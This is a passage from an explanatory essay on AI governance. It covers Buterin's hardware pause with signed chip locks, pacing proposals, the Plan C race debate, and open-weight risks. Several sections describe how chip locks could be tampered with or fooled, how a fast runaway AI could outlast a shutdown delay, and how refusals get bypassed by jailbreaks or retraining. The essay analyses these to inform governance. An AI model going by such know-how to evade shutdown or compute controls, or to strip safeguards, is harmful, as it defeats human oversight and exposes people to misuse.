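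The weekly schedule also delays a shutdown. Buterin argued that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast battle between people and a runaway AI. But the hardware could run for up to a week after a body refused to sign, which is a very long time for an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people. Requiring signatures more often would shorten the delay but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

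### Tampering and old chips

TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a rule for a few factories could cover much of the supply. The harder task is to keep the lock working after a chip reaches an owner who wants to remove it. If a technician could disable each lock in an hour, about 600 technicians could unlock a data center with 100,000 chips in a month, which would be easy for a large government. The lock therefore has to be part of the processor, so that removing it destroys the chip. It also needs a reliable clock, or an owner could set back the time and reuse old signatures.

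Researchers have been working on such locks for several years. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at the Center for a New American Security, found that many chips already had much of the necessary technology but it needed to be far more secure. Petrie, Aarne, David Dalrymple (who proposed the Open Agency Architecture) and others have since worked on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". In their design, a secure processor checks what the AI chip is doing, and a protective enclosure can disable the chip if someone tampers with it.

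Existing security hardware falls well short of this. In October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from the protected parts of recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the computer, which a government evading a pause would have. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argued against kill switches in August 2025, saying they would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. An attacker who found a flaw in the lock might be able to shut down AI hardware around the world, or keep it running during a pause. Attackers might also forge signatures, since AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography.

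Coinlive quotes a critic who called the proposal naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but thought other pauses would be harder. The main decisions would come before the dangerous period, and cheating would require manufacturing new hardware, which takes months of preparation, rather than secretly flipping a few switches.

This is an advantage over a treaty that relies on promises, but chips made before the rule would have no lock. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's total AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip had a lock from tomorrow and the old ones stayed in use, unlocked chips would still supply 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. It would take almost two years before the soft pause could cut available computing power by 90%, and almost four before it could cut it by 99%.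 A country that refused to take part could also build its own chips and block random inspections.

### How much time would a pause buy?

One way to measure a cut is by how many years of growth it reverses. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a cut by a factor of c takes it back by

ln c / ln g years

If the computing power used for leading models grows fourfold a year, a tenfold cut equals about 1.7 years of growth and a hundredfold cut about 3.3 years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown faster than that since 2020, at about fivefold a year.

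| Growth per year | Tenfold cut (90%) | Hundredfold cut (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold, total AI computing power | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 4-fold, for illustration | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 5-fold, training of leading models | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

The last figures hold only if the largest training runs shrink as much as total computing power. They may not, because a government could give most of the remaining computing power to one project. If the largest run had used 2% of the world's computing power before a 90% cut, a project could repeat it with a fifth of what was left. A 99% cut would make this impossible, because only 1% of the original computing power would remain.

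Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, developers limited to a tenth of their former computing power could do as much after one year as they once did with 30% of it, and after two years as much as with 90%. After a hundredfold cut, they could do only as much after two years as they once did with 9%. Researchers would probably improve algorithms more slowly during a pause, because they need computing power to test their ideas and increasingly rely on AI to help. But an AI that had already learned to do research efficiently could weaken the effect of a tenfold cut much sooner.

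Buterin called both liability and the pause stopgaps, because he guessed that in five years a laptop could do what a supercomputer does now. His guess is too fast for training a leading model. If the training uses 100,000 chips, each ten times as powerful as a laptop, one laptop would have to become about 16 times more effective every year to match them in five years. With algorithms improving threefold a year and laptops getting 40% faster each year, the yearly gain would be about 4.2-fold, or roughly 1,300-fold over five years instead of the necessary millionfold.

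For running a finished model, his guess may be too slow. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip matched the test scores of the leading models from less than a year earlier. But developers train those smaller models in data centers too, often with help from larger models. A pause would therefore slow laptop models as well, but it wouldn't affect those people had already downloaded.

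The pause would also stop many of the defenders' own AI systems. Companies could still install air filters and patches during a two-year pause, but they would have much less computing power for finding software flaws or proving code correct, so Buterin's wartime year would rely heavily on human work. Defenders would need to do as much of the AI-intensive work as possible before the pause began.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

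On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is close to Buterin's idea of creating the ability to slow down before anyone needs it, and the chips he proposes could be one of the tools.

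Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out what Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes as a five-part vision for legislation. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

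If a company would otherwise produce such a model every six months, adding 90 days to each cycle would slow it by about a third. That would not fully offset the doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. But the wait would apply to each new generation, including the first, while the soft pause does nothing until an emergency. Inspectors could also use the wait to find a problem that nobody would otherwise recognize as an emergency. Buterin's concern about militaries also applies to Amodei's plan, since an American law could exempt the Pentagon and would not bind Chinese companies.

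On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. A rule built around one measure can steer developers toward progress that the measure doesn't capture, a weakness Buterin also saw in SB-1047.

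The soft pause avoids this problem by limiting hardware, which has mattered in every generation of AI so far. But it would stop a hospital's model along with a dangerous one, while OpenAI's limits wouldn't affect existing models. It may be most sensible to use inspections and short waits routinely and keep the hardware pause for emergencies.

### Does Buterin still think a slowdown is possible?

Buterin still supported the pause in 2025. That December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centers. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Buterin preferred to build a pause button for use if the risks became more acute. A moratorium needs no new chips and can work gradually. If computing power would otherwise grow fourfold a year, freezing it would leave the world with a tenth of the expected amount after 1.7 years. But people would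 lose the benefits of the added computing power from the start, even if no emergency ever came.

In a post on 11 July 2026, Vitalik Buterin remained open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, according to *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), by the Russian state broadcaster RT. He worried about plans that would leave a few governments or large companies in control. He also proposed agreeing in advance on indicators of serious risk, such as a severe economic crisis or a large security threat. He acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory plan for the transition to superintelligence.

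The pessimism that Dobler reported in early November is compatible with this position, since someone can think a pause would be useful and still doubt that governments will agree to one. In an essay on 28 November, Buterin claimed only "medium confidence" in his views about AI. He also rejected a pause led by a few companies and suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights among several countries, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Like the three signatures, this would make it harder for one organization to control a powerful AI alone.

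His pessimism is understandable, because the soft pause needs rival governments to cooperate before they have seen a catastrophe. The advance indicators could help them agree on when to stop signing, but not on when to start making the chips. If governments waited for an economic crisis or a major attack before ordering the first locks, they couldn't make a 90% cut for almost two more years.

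## Should powerful AI be held by a few careful companies or spread widely?

Unless governments agree on a pause, companies will keep building more powerful AI, and somebody will control it. Spreading it widely makes it harder for one company or country to dominate everyone else. It also gives better tools to hospitals, small software projects and other defenders, but attackers get the same tools. If a few careful companies keep the best models to themselves, fewer attackers and fewer defenders have them, and everyone else has to trust the companies.

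### One world project or many rivals

In 2023 some people who feared superintelligence wanted a single international project to build it. One proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would have given one body the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Buterin objected that if such a consortium succeeded, it would naturally turn into a minimal world government, and that people did not seem to trust anyone with that much power. He cited his nine polls, in which majorities preferred delay even to a monopoly held by an international body. He also feared that restricting AI to a few licensed developers might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of permanent totalitarian rule.

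The polls offered a choice between delay and monopoly, but not wide release, so they don't show that people want powerful AI in everyone's hands. A delay for everyone is also the first choice of the writer Scott Alexander, whom Buterin opposed in 2026. After seeing the results, Buterin wondered whether people would prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and a rule that all permitted models must be open source.

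The main alternative to a single project is to have many companies build many AIs, so that none becomes far stronger than the rest. Buterin called this "polytheistic AI" and doubted that it would last. Ethereum's computers run several independently written programs, and its developers want no single program to control more than half the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. If one AI pulled ahead after AIs had become more powerful than people, Buterin saw nothing that could restore the balance. He also thought people might end up as the AIs' pets even if the balance held.

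### When a small lead becomes a large one

Buterin's worry about balance depends partly on whether growth is exponential or faster. If two rivals grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's relative advantage stays the same, but it increases if growth is faster than exponential.

Suppose company A has an AI that scores 2 on some scale of capability, company B has one that scores 1, and both scores double every year. After three years the scores are 16 and 8, so A's is still twice B's. But if AI speeds up AI research, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, the ratio between the scores grows even if B stays the same amount of time behind.

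| Time for capability to double | A's advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* relied on the second-best AI to build the defenses. But that AI could stay six months behind the best one and still become far too weak to compete with it.

The table leaves out any help B gets from A's progress. In practice, followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and copy ideas that have already proved useful. Capability also has no natural unit. An AI that scores 64 times higher on some scale may still have to wait for factories or laboratories.

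### Plan A, Plan C and the case against quitting

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the dispute of late 2026 with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By that definition, supporters of SURA hold that careful AI companies must stop even if their rivals continue, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that careful countries should restrict AI even if others race on. Alexander objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

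He would prefer Plan A, a worldwide pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, which Buterin summarizes roughly as follows:

1. Companies that take safety seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe, meaning that its goals fit human values.
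4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Some invented numbers help explain why Alexander opposes quitting. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a worldwide pause, and that AI turns out well 90% of the time if there is one. Without a pause, it turns out well 50% of the time if careful companies lead and 20% of the time if they have quit. If the careful companies stay, the overall chance of a good outcome is

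0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

Quitting would have to raise the chance of a worldwide pause from 20% to 54% to do as well. The answer depends heavily on assumptions about what happens without a pause.

| Chance of a good outcome without a pause if careful companies lead | The same chance if they quit | Chance of a pause needed to justify quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 45% | 29% |
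| 10% | 5% | 25% |

Quitting is hard to justify if careful companies make the race much safer, but much easier if they make little difference or if Plan C would almost certainly fail. Mowshowitz thinks people who expect Plan C to fail have good arguments, though he isn't fully convinced. He also doubts that quitting would hurt the fallback as much as Alexander fears, and expects reasonable forms of SURA to help both plans.

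### A plan that every side could adopt

Buterin published his reply, *Contra Scott on SURA*, on 28 November. He based his main objection on an essay by Alexander, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", which calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for people who are wrong. Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon, because anyone who believes they are the good guys, as most people in a conflict do, can use the same reasoning to race for superintelligence.

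Buterin compared Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he found "openly domineering and jingoistic". He thought Alexander's tone was much wiser, but that the two plans amounted to the same thing.

Racing may also fail to give a careful company more time for safety work, because it works only if rivals can't keep pace. Suppose less careful companies will reach dangerous AI in 30 months and a careful one will reach it in 27, which leaves three months for safety work. If the careful company speeds up and gets there in 24 months, it has six. But if its rivals speed up too and get there in 27, the careful company is back to three months, and the world has three fewer months to prepare.

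According to EconoTimes, Buterin warned that several safety-minded companies could set off a race among themselves, with each treating faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. Pressure to protect a lead would also reward secrecy and an ever narrower view of whom to trust. He described this as a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He added that the leading companies' plans for sharing the wealth from AI focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim.

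Buterin also argued that neither of two common forecasts leads naturally to Plan C. If AI will be like the industrial revolution, it seems natural to share it with all of humanity. If it might destroy the world within three years, the obvious question seems to be why anyone is building it. Alexander's answer, that others will build it anyway, is a serious one, but every company in the race can give it.

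### Analogies for the lesser evil

Alexander replied that he also wanted the parties to bargain, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. But he denied that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that he would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils and sees no reason to stop.

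Pace, writing on LessWrong, offers analogies in which the lesser evil is still a grave danger. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and another group arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterward. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety". Pace asks whether an employee should stay or should quit and condemn both companies.

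The analogies differ mainly in how dangerous the better side's weapon would be after that side won. Ukraine's army would not threaten to kill everyone after a victory, but a careful company could lose control of a superintelligence, so Pace's comparison seems closer on that point. However, in the Mexican example he asks what the government should do after defeating the cartels, while Alexander asks what to do when nobody has stopped the worse side.

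*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a conditional pause as an alternative to racing or giving up. A leading company would stop its research on more capable AI, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if others did not follow. This answers much of Alexander's concern, because a company with a six-month lead could stop for three months and still be ahead. The hard part is deciding whether others have followed, because the evidence about their intentions would be ambiguous.

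Mowshowitz thinks anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". But he thinks the two camps differ less in practice than they first appear to, and he agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for the possibility that a general pause never comes.

### What open weights spread

Other developers are already publishing powerful models, whatever the careful companies decide. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, made a year of unresolved policy arguments urgent in July 2026.

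American officials are particularly concerned about *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's answers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The six include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but say these companies broke the terms of use and hid what they were doing.

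Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. According to EconoTimes, he argued that published weights reduce closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. Published weights also make countries less dependent on a few firms that could cut them off.

Distillation makes a lead harder to keep, which helps keep rivals in balance. But developers can only distill a model they can query, so a company following Plan C has a strong reason to withhold its best model from everyone, including defenders. If all the leading companies did this, open-weight models might fall much further behind.

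Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for wide access in a Wall Street Journal article on 28 July. 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, recounts his example that if only one person can afford a superintelligent lawyer, that person can win in court even when they are in the wrong, but if everyone has one, the courts become fairer than they are today. Zuckerberg concludes that safety should rest on a balance of power rather than on one benevolent superintelligence, which could never satisfy people whose values conflict.

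The example works because one lawyer can answer another. But a second biologist can't undo the release of a virus, so defenders also need clean air, vaccines and time. Zuckerberg does not argue for publishing everything, and wrote in 2025 that Meta would be careful about which capabilities to make open source.

Open weights also spread the model but not the computing power to run it. If each copy needs one chip, a company with 100,000 chips can run 100,000 copies, while a person with one chip can run only one. This limits how well open weights can check a large company's power. It also means that a large defender can run more copies than a small group of criminals who use the same model.

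The most serious drawback of publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If a company learns that its online service is helping people make pathogens, it can block those requests, ban the customers or shut the service down. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do none of this, and users can train away the model's refusals. A company that waits can still publish later, which is a good argument for delay when the danger is unclear. But this has to be weighed against Buterin's fear that a monopoly on superintelligence might be just as hard to undo as publishing a model.

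The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 strengthen the case for caution. Mowshowitz warned on 3 December that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models lacked a large lead. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were closed, so their developers could warn the government and withhold the methods. If an open-weight model had been equally capable, any attacker could have used it to search for the same weaknesses.

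### Misuse and defense so far

Public evidence shows that people can misuse open-weight models, but not that these models have caused a catastrophe. In August 2025 the security company ESET discovered ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, that used an OpenAI open-weight model to write its malicious code. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it proved that the method worked but not that criminals were using it.

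That month OpenAI also reported that it had trained the larger version of the model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model remained weaker than o3, a closed model the company had already released, and did not reach the level of risk that OpenAI classifies as "high". This is a sensible test to run before publishing weights, but the company that ran it wanted to publish them, and better retraining methods could appear later.

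Safeguards vary widely between models. In September 2025 a US government center at NIST tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common trick for getting around refusals. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Good safeguards still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have been monitoring them. Misuse of closed models is therefore easier to discover, which makes the public record of misuse hard to interpret.

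The delay between closed and open models gives defenders some time. In early November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, had been able to compromise Firefox. Z.AI has published the weights of earlier GLM models. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox about seven months earlier. The two results may not be equally impressive, but the time between them is close to the usual six-month delay.

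Mozilla used its early access well, but many organizations would not have finished patching in time. If they keep up Verizon's estimated pace, installing half of the remaining important patches every 55 days, about 10% will still be uninstalled after six months.

Defenders also have good uses for open weights. In April 2025, Cisco published Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model that organizations can run without sending sensitive data to another company. That October, OpenAI published models that help online platforms sort harmful content by their own rules. These are examples of what open weights make possible, but they don't measure how many attacks the tools have prevented.

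Another approach is to publish models that never learned the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models remained good at other tasks, and they did not regain the missing knowledge even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the protection. It may also be hard to keep a much more capable model from working out what its developers removed.

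### Sharing access without giving up control

A company can let the public use a model without publishing its weights, although the debate often treats access and control as the same thing. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) combines public access with a waiting period proposed by Amodei. Under Patel's rule, a company could not use a model to help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

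This rule would narrow the gap between what companies have and what everyone else can use. It would also let outsiders find problems before a flawed model helped train the next one. A company that thought a model too dangerous to release could not use it to build a stronger one, so the rule would have some of the effect of a pause. But rivals could distill the model during the 90 days, and the company could still change its prices or refuse customers.

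Buterin's "transparent sandbox" would deal with that last problem by dividing control of the weights among countries. A language model processes text through many layers, one after another. In a simple version of the idea, data centers in three countries could each hold a third of the layers and pass their results to the next center. No country could run the model alone, and any one of them could stop it.

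| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Secret internal model | The developer's staff | The developer |
| Early access for defenders | Selected organizations | The developer |
| Public online service | Most people | The developer |
| Split weights | Anyone the countries agree to serve | Any of the countries |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody |

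Splitting the weights would make the model slower. It normally produces one token at a time, so data would have to pass through all three countries for each token. If that took a quarter of a second, a single conversation would run at four tokens per second, far below the 50 that Buterin wants on his laptop. The system could handle many conversations at once, so it might still be useful for research or for checking important software.

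The arrangement would be only as trustworthy as the countries in it. Two of them could pool their parts and try to train a replacement for the third country's part, or use the model's answers to distill a copy. The organization that trains the model would normally have all the weights before anyone divided them, so the countries would also have to share control of the training. They would need to agree to cooperate before any of them had the model.
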